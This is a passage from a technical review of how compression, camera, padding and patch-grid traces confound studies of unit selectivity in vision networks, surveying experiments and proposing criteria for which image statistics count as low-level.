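To test whether the traces also affect recognition, Ramos and colleagues assigned each picture the most common category among the training pictures with the most similar embeddings. Then they changed the processing of the training pictures in several ways.

When all the training pictures had one JPEG setting and the test picture had another, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when they all matched. But when the processing correlated with the category, accuracy changed a good deal for some encoders. It fell if pictures of the wrong categories shared the test picture's setting and those of the right category didn't. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, and the effect of interpolation was mostly insignificant. The image-text encoders were again the most affected and the self-supervised ones the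 least.

This is what we would expect from the equation in the first section, since compression does harm only when it differs between the categories.

To test whether encoders detect the camera used, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, from the same angle and without flash. Given one photograph, each encoder had to find the matching one from the other camera among a set of distractors. Every encoder did worse when the distractors came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. One encoder succeeded almost every time with the other distractors but less than 85% of the time with these.

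Since both photographs in a pair show the same thing, a difference in subject can't explain this result. A person might still notice differences in sharpness or colour between the cameras, since most of the phones were released in 2018 or later and the other cameras in 2014 or earlier. A difference can confound a contrast design whether or not people can see it, but its visibility affects whether the standard controls would detect it.

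### Why encoders learn the traces

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) argues that encoders respond to these traces because the traces help predict the label during training. If many bird photographs come from one website and many kitchen photographs from another, a compression mark is a clue to the category.

Cramér's V measures the association between two properties, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when one determines the other as fully as possible. Between JPEG settings and image category, V was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, the usual version with 1,000 categories, and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000. Both values are tiny and may be partly due to chance, because with so many categories even unrelated properties give a V of roughly 0.03 in ImageNet-1k and 0.04 in ImageNet-21k unless the calculation corrects for it. ImageNet-21k would still have the higher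 value after the correction.

Encoders trained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive to the traces than the same architectures trained on ImageNet-1k. This fits the explanation, but it is weak evidence by itself because the two datasets also differ in size and number of categories.

In a controlled experiment, Stojnić and colleagues randomly assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet category. They then recompressed every training picture, using its category's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. When p is 100%, the setting narrows the possible categories from 1,000 to about 45.

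The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on each version. At p = 0, a probe could hardly detect the JPEG setting. As p rose, the probe improved, and compression interfered more with recognition. The strongest associations also lowered accuracy on ordinary test pictures, because the network had come to depend on an association that those pictures lacked. When compression and category were strongly linked in training, probes also became better at detecting resizing, camera make and aperture (the width of the lens opening), which the researchers had not linked to anything. They concluded that the network had learned to use fine pixel-level marks in general. Results were similar for transformers and when the researchers used resizing instead of compression.

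So an association in the training data can cause sensitivity, but the natural association in ImageNet may not be strong enough to explain the sensitivity of ordinary networks. V is roughly equal to p in this experiment, so most of the planted associations were far stronger than 0.047. The ordinary ResNet-50 revealed more about compression than the one trained at p = 0, which suggests that the natural association has some effect. But recompressing the pictures at random also covers up older traces, which could account for part of the difference.

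A photograph's subject can also be associated with its camera settings. In about 40 million captioned pictures from the web collection Re-LAION-2B, football photographs tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, since photographers usually stand far from the players. The researchers grouped the captions into 6,238 topics and built three sets of 6.4 million pictures, in which the association between topic and camera settings was 0.396, 0.255 or 0.166. The type of camera interfered more with networks trained on the set with the strongest association, but the probe results were less conclusive. The sets also contained different mixtures of topics and settings, so this comparison is less controlled than the one with planted JPEG settings.

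### What blur and colour changes do during training

Self-supervised encoders usually learn by matching differently altered copies of the same picture. If one copy is blurred and the other is grey, fine detail and exact colour are poor clues to which copies match. Ramos and colleagues suspected that this training makes encoders less sensitive to traces of processing and of the camera. They trained an image-text encoder with and without similar alterations, and found that the alterations made it much less sensitive to traces of processing but reduced its sensitivity to traces of the camera less consistently.

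Stojnić and colleagues tested the same idea on a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures. They added blur, random colour changes (colour jitter) and greyscale conversion to the usual training alterations. In the table, "effect" means the difference in accuracy between cases where the trace helps recognition or retrieval and cases where it hinders them.

| Measure | Chance | Usual training | With blur, colour jitter and greyscale |
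|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting detected by a probe | 16.7% | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Resizing detected by a probe | 33.3% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Camera make detected by a probe | 11.1% | 23.8% | 21.4% |
| Effect of JPEG setting | – | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Effect of resizing | – | 4.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Effect of camera type | – | 3.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Ordinary recognition accuracy | – | 78.2% | 77.3% |

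The effect of the JPEG setting fell by almost half and the other two by more than half, while accuracy dropped by 0.9 points. Blur alone reduced sensitivity to processing but had little effect on sensitivity to the camera. But alterations can't fully explain the differences between encoders. Ramos and colleagues point out that SigLIP encodes less about JPEG settings than some other image-text encoders, although it wasn't trained with heavy alterations either. Self-supervised encoders are also affected, because two copies of one picture still share some traces.

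### From a detectable trace to a unit's response

The table also shows that a network can encode a trace without relying on it much. A probe of the ordinary ResNet-50 identified an image's JPEG setting more than twice as often as chance, yet the setting changed recognition by only 2.7 points even when it lined up perfectly with the category. When the researchers combined the added alterations with an extra layer trained to hide JPEG settings, a probe was still right 24.7% of the time, but the effect on recognition fell to 0.3 points.

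A probe can combine many small signals. Suppose that a change of compression shifts each of 1,000 numbers in an embedding by a tenth of its usual spread, which is a d' of 0.1. If the numbers vary independently, a probe that adds them up with the right signs reaches a d' of 0.1 × √1000, or about 3.2, and tells the two compression settings apart 94% of the time. But if face images and other images differed in compression, this would add only 0.1 to any one unit's d' for faces, which matters little if that d' is 1.5. Real shifts are probably less even, and an experimenter who searches thousands of units for the most selective ones may pick out those with the largest shifts.

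Stojnić and colleagues trained probes on the output of each of a ResNet-50's five blocks of layers. Probes on the second block detected the traces well, and those on the third did better. In deeper blocks, the traces became harder to detect in the ordinary network, but they kept getting easier to detect through the last block in the network trained with a strong link between compression and category. The added blur and colour changes lowered the scores.

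These traces are therefore a greater concern for units in the middle of an ordinary network than for those near its output. This is a rough guide, since the probes measured whole blocks. None of these studies compared a single unit's d' for faces before and after equating compression, so step 5 of the argument is untested for these traces.

### How two sets of images acquire different traces

An experimenter who needs pictures of faces and buildings might well take the faces from FFHQ, a popular public collection, and the buildings from another, LSUN. FFHQ stores its pictures as PNG files, which lose nothing when saved. LSUN's church photographs were saved as JPEGs at quality 75, according to Parmar and colleagues. Every building picture would then have gone through a strong compression that the face pictures had not.

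Websites can create the same problem without anyone choosing a file format. Suppose the faces come from a site where users upload large photographs, and someone cuts out the faces and enlarges them to 224 pixels. The houses come from an estate agent's site, which shrinks every picture, sharpens it and saves it at quality 75. The enlargement makes the faces smooth, while the houses have fringes at their edges and compression artifacts. The cameras probably differ too, since portraits and houses call for different lenses. Both sets may still look normal on a screen.

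Networks trained to detect artificial pictures can also learn to rely on compression. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined GenImage, a large collection in which the real photographs are JPEGs, mostly at quality 96, and the artificial pictures are PNGs. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* also describes this bias in a 2024 appendix on JPEG effects. Grommelt and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, trained to tell the two kinds of picture apart, on real FFHQ faces. It called 80% of them real when they were PNGs, 95% after compression at quality 95, and 100% at quality 60. Since every picture was real, compression can't have helped by destroying a generator's marks, so the network must have treated compression itself as a sign of a real photograph.

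The photographs also varied in size, while each generator produced pictures of one fixed size, so shrinking everything to 224 pixels left different traces in the two kinds of picture. Grommelt and colleagues trained new detectors on pictures with matching compression and similar sizes. Average accuracy across eight generators rose from 72% to 83%, even though the training set shrank from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000. Here too, detectors could do better in training by using the cue, so the experiment is mainly evidence about flaws in how image collections are put together.

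File names may not reveal a picture's compression history. In one of the collections that Grommelt and colleagues list, most of the real photographs had been JPEGs before someone saved them as PNGs. Saving the real and generated pictures at one JPEG quality is a sensible start, and *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) describes a version of GenImage repaired roughly this way. The histories still differ, though, because a picture compressed twice differs from one compressed once. Saving copies of both sets at several qualities would at least show how strongly a unit responds to compression.

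The standard controls would remove some of these differences. Matching the full amplitude spectrum corrects a general loss of fine detail, and rewriting the pixel values must disturb the bunched coefficients. But matching the spectrum doesn't control how edges and blocks line up, and matching luminance alone leaves the colour fringes and the coarser colours of 4:2:0 subsampling largely intact. None of these studies measured how much of a trace remains after SHINE.

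Using artificial pictures does not reliably avoid this problem either. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion, all compressed with the same high-quality setting. A probe on that network detected JPEG settings 30% of the time and resizing 62% of the time, about as often as after training on real photographs. The researchers suspect that the generator had copied the traces in its own training pictures, along with their links to particular subjects. If so, artificial faces and houses could differ in their traces even when the same program saved them all.

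## What do image borders and positions reveal to a network?

If every face in an experiment sits in the middle of a grey square and every house fills its frame, SHINE could match the two sets perfectly without removing this difference. When an object slides sideways across a plain background, the picture keeps the same set of pixel values and amplitude spectrum, and only the phases change.

The position of an object can affect a convolutional network's responses because filters at the border extend past the edge of the image. Without this border effect, position should hardly matter. The network applies the same filters everywhere, so when a face moves, the responses would move with it and their average would stay the same.

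### Zero padding on a blank image

A 3×3 filter can't be centred on a border pixel unless there are values beyond the edge of the image. Most convolutional networks therefore use zero padding, a frame of zeros around the image and around the feature maps of later layers. Without it, the maps would shrink at every layer.

A 3-by-3 averaging filter gives different outputs in the middle, at the edges and at the corners of a zero-padded image, even when every pixel in the image is 1. Well inside the image, the filter averages nine ones and gives 1. At an edge, three of the nine values are padding zeros, so it gives 6/9. At a corner, five are zeros, so it gives 4/9.

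Each additional padded layer carries the border's effect one position further inwards. From the middle of an edge towards the centre, the first layer's outputs are 0.67, 1, 1 and 1. A second layer of the same kind, with its own frame of zeros, gives 0.56, 0.89, 1 and 1, and a third gives 0.48, 0.81, 0.96 and 1. Networks also shrink their maps along the way, which leaves fewer positions between the border and the centre. A 224-pixel image often ends up as a map of 7 by 7 positions, whose centre is only the fourth position from the border, so four padded layers at that size are enough to reach it.

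Many networks first subtract the average colour of their training pictures, so a zero in the first layer's input stands for a mid-grey. A cut-out on that same grey has no visible frame in the first layer, but one appears in the next because the constants added by the first layer make the blank background non-zero. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect in a network given an input of all zeros. The first layer's average map was uniform, the second had a border one position wide, and the border thickened in later layers until lines began to spread inwards.

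### Reading position from a trained network

In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested whether trained networks contain such a map. They froze two networks trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and ResNet-152, and trained one small extra layer to turn their feature maps into a picture that brightens steadily from left to right. The target was the same for every photograph, so the photographs' content did not help predict it.

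They scored the results by rank correlation. On new photographs, the extra layer scored 0.74 with VGG16 and 0.93 with ResNet-152, but only 0.01 when it worked directly from the pixels. On a plain white image, the scores with the two networks were higher, at 0.87 and 0.99. Position was also easier to read from deeper layers, with the score rising from 0.10 in the first of VGG16's five blocks to 0.66 in the last.

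To test whether padding was the source, the researchers removed it from VGG16, and the score on photographs fell from 0.74 to 0.38. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network had learned its weights with padding and removing it may have disrupted much else. They also added a frame of zeros to the extra layer when it worked directly from the pixels. Its score rose from 0.01 to 0.27, and to 0.40 with a frame two pixels wide.

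A readable map of position is not in itself a problem for a contrast design. Any part of a unit's response that depends only on location is the same for faces and houses, so it cancels in the difference. Position becomes a problem when the unit's response to an object depends on where the object is.

### When the same object gets a different response

A very simple filter can have this property, such as one that gives each pixel the value of its right-hand neighbour. If a row of pixels is 0 everywhere except for one bright dot of value 1, the filter's largest output is 1 unless the dot is at the far left. There, the dot is no pixel's right-hand neighbour, so it never appears in the output and the largest value is 0.

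Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that networks can learn to use image borders to tell where something is. They placed an identical patch in the top left or the bottom right of an image. A one-layer network with a single 5-by-5 filter and a final step that kept only the largest response learned to tell the two positions apart perfectly.

In a second experiment, the task was to say whether a small red block lay to the left or the right of a green one. During training, all the pairs with red on the left were near the top of the image and all the others near the bottom. The researchers then tested the networks on new pictures with the same arrangement and on pictures with top and bottom swapped:

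| Treatment of the border | Same arrangement | Top and bottom swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Usual zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Opposite sides joined | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wider zero padding, so that the filter covers every pixel equally often | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With the usual padding, the network learned the height of the blocks instead of their order. Training rewarded this, as it did with the outlines used by Funke and colleagues, so an ordinary network may not do the same.

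The first row is surprising because Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Position, Padding and Predictions* that a network without padding cannot encode position. The two findings probably concern different things. Without padding, a blank image gives a blank map, which contains no information about position. But an object near the border still passes under the filter fewer times than one near the center. A 3-by-3 filter covers an inner pixel nine times, while it covers a corner pixel four times with the usual padding and only once without it. Removing the padding would therefore make a unit's response to an object depend more on the object's position.

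Kayhan and van Gemert also tested networks trained only on ordinary ImageNet categories. They shrank photographs to 56 pixels, put each one in the top left or bottom right of a black square, and added a black margin of up to 512 pixels around the square. They froze the filters and trained only a classifier on top to identify the corner. It succeeded further from the image border with ImageNet filters than with random ones. When they trained a whole ResNet-18 on the task, it could still identify the corner 128 pixels from the border. No pixel in a 224-pixel image is more than 112 pixels from the border, so the border's effect can extend to every position in such an image.

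The clearest case of harm comes from a traffic-light detector. Alsallakh and colleagues noticed that it easily found a small light in one frame of a road video but missed it in the next, after the car had moved slightly. The missed light lay in a horizontal band where padding had distorted the feature maps. The detector gave it a score of 7% there, but a high score when the researchers shifted the whole picture up or down. When they retrained the detector with each map padded with a mirrored copy of its edge instead of zeros, a standard measure of its accuracy rose from 50% to 57%.

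They also found that the usual image size of 224 pixels makes the effect lopsided. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time starts on the zero at the left of a 224-pixel row but stops at the last real pixel, before the zero on the right. With 225 pixels, it covers both zeros. Average filters were visibly lopsided in ResNets trained at 224 pixels and mostly symmetrical in those trained at 225. In a network trained at the usual size, an object that touches the left edge may therefore get a different response from one that touches the right.

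Single units can specialise in detecting the image border. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) describes how to find them from their activation patterns and argues that they probably exist in the vast majority of networks trained with fixed padding. Position information also survives when each channel, or feature map, is averaged over all positions. According to *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), this is because the information lies in the differences between channels. If one channel responds mainly to objects on the left and another to objects on the right, comparing their averages shows where an object was.

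### One-pixel shifts

Position can also matter away from the border, because a network that shrinks a map by keeping every second value can cause the same aliasing as crude resizing. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) gives an example with max-pooling, a common step that keeps the larger value of each pair. The row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1. If we shift the row by one pixel, every pair contains a 1, and the output is 1, 1, 1, 1. The average doubles from 0.5 to 1, although a person would see the same stripes. The paper's remedy is to blur the values slightly before discarding any.

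*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that a fixed shift of one pixel fooled modern networks 30% of the time. One of its tests shrank each picture and placed it inside a larger frame, a format the networks had never seen in training, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the failures. Those failures still matter to experimenters who use cut-outs on plain backgrounds, because these images have the same unfamiliar format.

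Vision transformers have a coarser version of the problem, because their square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, lie on a fixed grid. When a white square 16 pixels wide exactly fills a 16-pixel patch, no patch has an edge inside it. If the square moves one pixel sideways, two patches contain an edge. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, point out that cutting an image into patches is the same as applying a filter as wide as the patch and moving it a whole patch at a time. Position codes based only on the distance between patches don't solve this, because the shift changes what is inside each patch.

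Michaeli and Soudry measured how often XCiT, a transformer, classified a picture correctly at every shift of up to six pixels in each direction. It classified 82.0% of unshifted pictures correctly, but only 70.9% correctly at every shift. Their redesigned version, which filters out detail too fine for the smaller feature maps, scored 81.8% and 81.3%, but took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the original.

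These shifts wrapped around, so pixels that left on one side came back on the other. When a real camera moves, new scenery comes into view. Shifman and Weiss (2024) simulated this in *Lost in Translation* and found that a one-pixel shift could significantly change the embedding for about 40% of test pictures in leading encoders such as DINOv2 and an open version of CLIP. Even networks designed to be unaffected by wrap-around shifts failed 11% of the time.

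Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, ran DINOv2 and DINOv3 with the patch grid in four positions and averaged the results. In a test of matching points between pictures, accuracy rose from 24.4% to 28.2% for DINOv2 and from 39.0% to 40.0% for DINOv3. The gains are mostly small, but they show that the grid's position affects the results.

If objects fall on the grid at random in both sets, this sensitivity only lowers d'. It becomes a confound if one set is aligned and the other isn't. Suppose a program places every face at the same pixel, while the houses fall at random. A unit like the one with the stripes might then always give 1 for faces, but give 1 for half the houses and 0.5 for the rest. The means are 1 and 0.75, the standard deviations are 0 and 0.25, and d' is about 1.4. A real unit adds up many patterns that don't line up so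 neatly, so I expect the usual effect to be far smaller.

### Position codes in transformers

A transformer compares patches without regard to their order, so its designers supply a position code with each patch. This gives the network position information even without padding. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) measured how much of that information remains in the output. They used 100 microscope pictures of materials that look alike in every direction, with no sky or ground to indicate position, and repeated the test on pure noise. For each picture, they trained a linear probe to predict horizontal and vertical position from a few patches, then tested it on the rest. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 or below is no better than guessing the average.

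| Encoder | Trained on | Microscope pictures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2 (small) | Images alone | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Masked autoencoder | Filling in hidden patches | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| SAM | Filling in patches, then outlining objects | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Standard vision transformer | Category labels | 0.07 | −0.05 |

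This nearly reverses the ranking for compression and camera traces, so an experimenter can't avoid both problems by choosing one family of encoders. CLIP could still be sensitive to position despite its low score, since a one-pixel shift might change its embeddings.

In the DINO encoders, a few channels were almost pure ramps, with values that rose steadily across the picture whatever it showed. Averaged over the whole picture, such a channel gives nearly the same value for a face and a house, so its d' should be close to zero. But researchers sometimes average only over the patches that an object covers. If the faces lie further to the right than the houses, a left-to-right ramp would look selective for faces.

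Networks may learn position because it helps them classify images. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) found that position information improves accuracy only on datasets where position correlates with category. Photographs taken by people tend to have this correlation, with the subject in the centre and the sky at the top.

### Cut-outs, ovals and black bars

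Vision scientists often centre their objects and scale them to a common size, because people see fine detail best at the centre of their gaze. This also removes the crudest position cues for a network, but it leaves several others. The studies above tested few pictures like these, so what follows is mostly inference from how padding and filters work.

Equal size usually means equal width or height, so objects of equal size can still differ in area. A ball 112 pixels across covers about 9,900 pixels, while a pencil 112 pixels long and 8 wide covers about 900. A unit that responds to any surface detail and averages over the whole map would respond about eleven times as strongly to the ball. Bainbridge and Oliva did control for area by equating the amount of white background between their groups.

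Distance from the border is harder to equate. Of two centred objects of the same height, one can come within 5 pixels of the left edge while the other stays 80 pixels away. A person may see no edge around a cut-out, because its grey background can continue across the screen, but a network's input always has a border, with zeros beyond it from the second layer on. House photographs that fill the frame meet the padding directly, often with a strong jump in brightness in the first layer.

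An oval aperture that hides the hair and background of a face adds a long, smooth contour at almost the same place in every picture. If the house pictures have rectangular frames, a unit that responds to that curve will appear selective for faces. Using the same oval for both sets removes the difference in shape, but the contour may still be stronger in one set if its pictures contrast more with the area around the oval. The contour also depends on the cropping tool, since some tools leave a jagged edge and others a soft one.

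Fitting a 3:2 landscape photograph into a 224-pixel square leaves black bars about 37 pixels high above and below it. If the house photographs are in landscape format and the face photographs are square, every house image gains two straight edges across its full width, and no face image has them. Matching the mean brightness would turn the bars grey and lighten the house between them, but the edges would remain. The closest test of such images is Kayhan and van Gemert's, which used small photographs on a black background. A classifier could use frozen ImageNet filters to tell where the photograph was.

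## How can one decide which statistics are low-level for a given network?

A program can compute hundreds of image properties without recognising anything, such as mean brightness, compression marks and the distance between an object and the image border. An experimenter can't match images on all of them, and most probably have no effect on a given unit, so the experimenter needs a way to choose which ones to match. Research on networks suggests at least five criteria, which often conflict, even for a property as familiar as texture.

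### Readable from early layers

Vision scientists call brightness low-level partly because the early stages of the visual system respond to it. For a network, we could train a linear probe to predict a statistic from the output of an early layer, and count the statistic as low-level if the probe predicts it accurately for new pictures.

This test could easily miss position and compression marks, although detecting them requires no recognition. Position was much easier to read from the last of VGG16's five blocks than from the first, and compression marks were easier to detect in a ResNet-50's third block than in its second.

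A more powerful probe causes the opposite error of counting high-level properties as low-level. The first layer of a network that recognises cats must contain the information that later layers use to recognise them. A probe as deep as those later layers could therefore detect cats from the first layer's output, even though the presence of a cat is not a low-level statistic.

### Available in an untrained network

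Even with random weights, a network's filters respond to some properties of an image. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested which properties a linear classifier can read from such a network. Each image showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. In both AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture.

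This ranking also predicted what the networks learned. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, colour was much easier to read from the trained network than shape, and when shape and texture both did, shape was easier to read than texture. In some layers of AlexNet, the less readable property became harder to read than it was before training. An untrained network is therefore a guide, requiring little compute, to which of several equally predictive cues training will favour.

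This criterion is a poor guide to what counts as low-level, though. It would make shape more low-level than texture, which came last, even though the textures could be told apart from a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and the shapes filled much of a square 128 pixels wide. Training can also create sensitivity that was barely present before, as Laskar and colleagues found for texture in AlexNet's second layer.

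### Learned early or easily

We could also look at which cues a network learns first. Several lines of research suggest that networks learn simple things before complicated ones, but the studies define "simple" differently.

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a small network to reproduce a curve from 200 points. The curve was the sum of ten sine waves, ranging from 5 to 50 cycles in steps of 5. The network learned the slower waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as strong as the slowest. This tendency to learn slowly varying functions first is called spectral bias.

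The frequencies here describe how quickly the function's output changes as its input changes, not how fine the detail in the image is, so they do not imply that networks learn coarse image detail before fine detail. For example, if a network's output is the strength of a grating with 100 cycles per image, the output rises steadily as the grating gets stronger, which makes it a smooth function of fine detail. If the correct answer instead switches between "face" and "house" ten times as mean brightness goes from 0 to 1, the function varies quickly even though it depends on the coarsest property of an image.

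Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, tested how the two kinds of frequency are related. They changed the labels of CIFAR-10 pictures by an amount that rose and fell with the strength of one chosen grating. A network learned this ripple more readily for coarse gratings than for fine ones. The two kinds of frequency are therefore linked in practice, but the cause is uncertain. Natural photographs vary more in their coarse detail, which gives a network more to learn from there, and the convolutional design may also contribute. Wider networks learned fast ripples more readily, so the order of learning also depends on the network.

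According to *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), research has found that networks first learn differences between the average pictures of the categories, then differences in how pairs of pixel values vary together, and only later more complex patterns. Mean brightness belongs to the first group and the amplitude spectrum to the second, so the standard controls cover part of what networks learn first. They miss the rest of the average picture, such as the bright sky at the top of most pictures of houses. The paper also suggests that networks may simply favour frequent patterns, and that frequent patterns in nature happen to be simple.

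Simplicity bias is the broader tendency to rely on simple cues over complicated ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested networks on artificial data in which several cues each predicted the label. A single threshold on the simplest cue separated the two categories. Along each of the other cues, the categories alternated in five stretches, so a classifier needed several thresholds. Replacing the simple cue with random values reduced the trained networks' score to 0.5, the level of guessing, which showed that they had learned nothing usable from the complicated cues. Randomising all the complicated cues instead left the score at a perfect 1.0.

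Photographs don't come divided into cues like this. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the evidence for extreme simplicity bias came from partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. The bias also depends on how the network is designed and trained. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reports an iterative training procedure that made networks extract more information from the photographs in such a task. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) mentions networks whose special activations bias them towards complicated functions.

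The amount of training data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels as briefly as possible:

total length = length of the rule + length of the corrections it needs

Suppose a simple shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of corrections per picture, while a complex rule takes 10,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The shortcut gives the shorter total description up to 24,750 pictures, and the complex rule gives the shorter one after that. Marty and colleagues found that networks switched cues in the order this account predicts on a partly artificial benchmark. A statistic that a network learns easily from a small dataset may therefore matter less to one trained on a large dataset.

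### Predictive cues and available cues

How much a network relies on a cue depends on the cue's predictivity and availability, which are easy to confuse. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily the network can extract the cue from the image.

Hermann and Lampinen found that a network can prefer an easier, more available cue to one that predicts the label better. They gave a network lists of ones and zeros with an easy cue in one half and a hard cue in the other. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, but the network preferred the easy cue even when that cue matched only 80% of the time.

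*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) tested the same trade-off with pictures. Each picture was 224 pixels wide and contained a circle and a square, placed at random without overlapping. The colour of each shape varied along a scale and indicated which of two categories the picture belonged to. The researchers used size to represent availability, and could change it independently of how reliable each colour was.

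They trained an 18-layer ResNet on these pictures and then compared its answers with the two colours. If the answers followed only the circle, the network's reliance score was 1, and if they followed only the square, it was −1. Some reliance on the circle is sensible because its colour really does help, so they subtracted the score of the best possible statistical classifier:

bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

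When both colours were right 90% of the time, the bias towards the circle grew as the circle became larger relative to the square. With the size ratio fixed at 4, the network was still biased towards the circle when the circle's colour was less reliable than the square's. Since the best classifier had the same information, predictivity can't explain this preference.

Hermann and colleagues also derived the trade-off for a simplified network with one layer of rectifiers. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger a × μ, where a is the cue's strength in the input and μ is the distance of each category's average from the boundary, in standard deviations. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 80% of the time has a μ of 0.84, so the less reliable cue should dominate once it is about one and a half times as strong as the other. The derivation relies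 on several approximations, so I wouldn't take the exact figure seriously for a real network. They found no such bias toward the stronger cue in a linear network.

A cue can be readily available to a network without being low-level. Shah and colleagues also used inputs that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. The digit was the simpler cue, although telling digits apart is a form of recognition. A low-level statistic can also be hard to learn. For example, a program can count whether a picture has an odd or even number of bright pixels without recognising anything, but this would be very hard for a network to learn.

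### Computable from small patches

Another criterion is that a statistic is low-level if we can calculate it in every small patch of a picture and average the results. An advantage of this criterion is that the experimenter has to specify the patch size. One can test this by training a network that can't combine information across patches, such as a BagNet, and checking whether it can predict the statistic.

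However, BagNets do well on ImageNet with patches 33 pixels wide, so at that size the criterion would make much of object recognition low-level. Smaller patches reduce this problem, but a patch 10 pixels wide contains no pairs of pixels more than 9 apart in either direction, so averages over such patches can't measure a gradual change from one side of the picture to the other. The criterion therefore excludes these gradual changes, which Şirin and colleagues found that networks can rely on, and it also excludes position.

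### Able to change the response when altered alone

The most direct test is to change one statistic, leave everything else as it was, and record the unit's response. In *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?*, Tariq, Tursun and colleagues (2018) did this with channels of networks such as VGG16. They used gratings of fixed contrast that varied only in spatial frequency, made of concentric rings so that orientation could not interfere. For each channel, they recorded how sharply the average response changed from one frequency to the next:

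score = Σ (human sensitivity at f) × |change in response at f|

The sum runs over the frequencies f. The weighting suited their goal of finding channels that predict how people judge image quality. An experimenter looking for confounds should leave the weighting out, because it gives less weight to frequencies that people see poorly.

Claman (2022), in *Comparing CNNs and the brain*, altered whole images and measured how AlexNet and VGG16 responded. Most layers responded most strongly when the balance of coarse and fine detail was close to that of natural images, although some earlier layers preferred finer detail. Randomly swapping pixels increased responses in early layers and reduced them in late layers. Because the same alteration can have opposite effects on two layers, a test on one layer doesn't show how another will respond.

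This criterion has a counterexample too. If a unit's response falls when we edit the eyes out of a face, the eyes matter to that unit, but they aren't a low-level statistic. We still need the definition from the first section to rule out such cases.

It is also hard to change one statistic without changing others. Sharpening a photograph, for example, alters its spectrum, contrast and histogram together. Gratings avoid this problem, but a unit may respond to fine detail only on something skin-coloured, and no grating would reveal that sensitivity. It is safer to alter the experiment's own photographs, making small changes in both sets.

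For a contrast design, I think the alteration test should be the deciding criterion, because it measures b, the unit's sensitivity in the first section's equation. The other criteria are mainly useful for choosing what to alter first.

### Encoded, used, or responsible for the selectivity

Researchers often go from claiming that a network detects compression to claiming that it relies on compression, and then to claiming that a face unit may really be a compression unit. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

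A probe can show that a network encodes a statistic by reading it from the activations on new pictures, provided the statistic can't be inferred from the pictures' content. The network doesn't necessarily use every statistic it encodes. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with lists, the easy cue remained fairly readable even when it was unrelated to the label and so could not help the network.

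To show that a network uses a statistic for its output, one has to change the statistic and find that the output changes. A suppression test does this by removing the cue. Shah and colleagues randomised either the simple cue or all the complicated ones, leaving the rest of each input unchanged.

We can't learn about a particular unit from either result. Suppose two units respond equally strongly to brightness, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. Brightness then has no effect on the output, so a suppression test will show no effect. Yet if the faces are brighter than the houses, both units will appear selective for faces solely because of brightness.

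To attribute a unit's selectivity to a statistic, we need to measure how much the statistic differs between the two image sets, how much altering it changes the unit's response, and how much selectivity remains when the sets are matched on it. Suppose a unit responds with 6 to faces and 3 to houses, and the faces score 0.2 higher on some measure of fine detail. If raising that measure by 0.1 in any picture raises the response by 0.5, the difference in fine detail should account for 1 of the gap of 3, and matching the sets on it should leave a gap of about 2.

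If the gap falls to 2, the explanation fits. If it falls to 0.5, the procedure has probably removed something else as well, or the response is more complicated than the equation. This check takes little more work than equating the sets and recomputing d', and it helps avoid attributing an effect to a statistic when the matching itself caused it.

### Images that match for a network but not for people

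Images that match for people can differ for a network, and the reverse also happens. *MAME* defines metamers as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. For example, two mixtures of coloured light can look identical to people. The paper presents a way to explore such images with feedback from human viewers.

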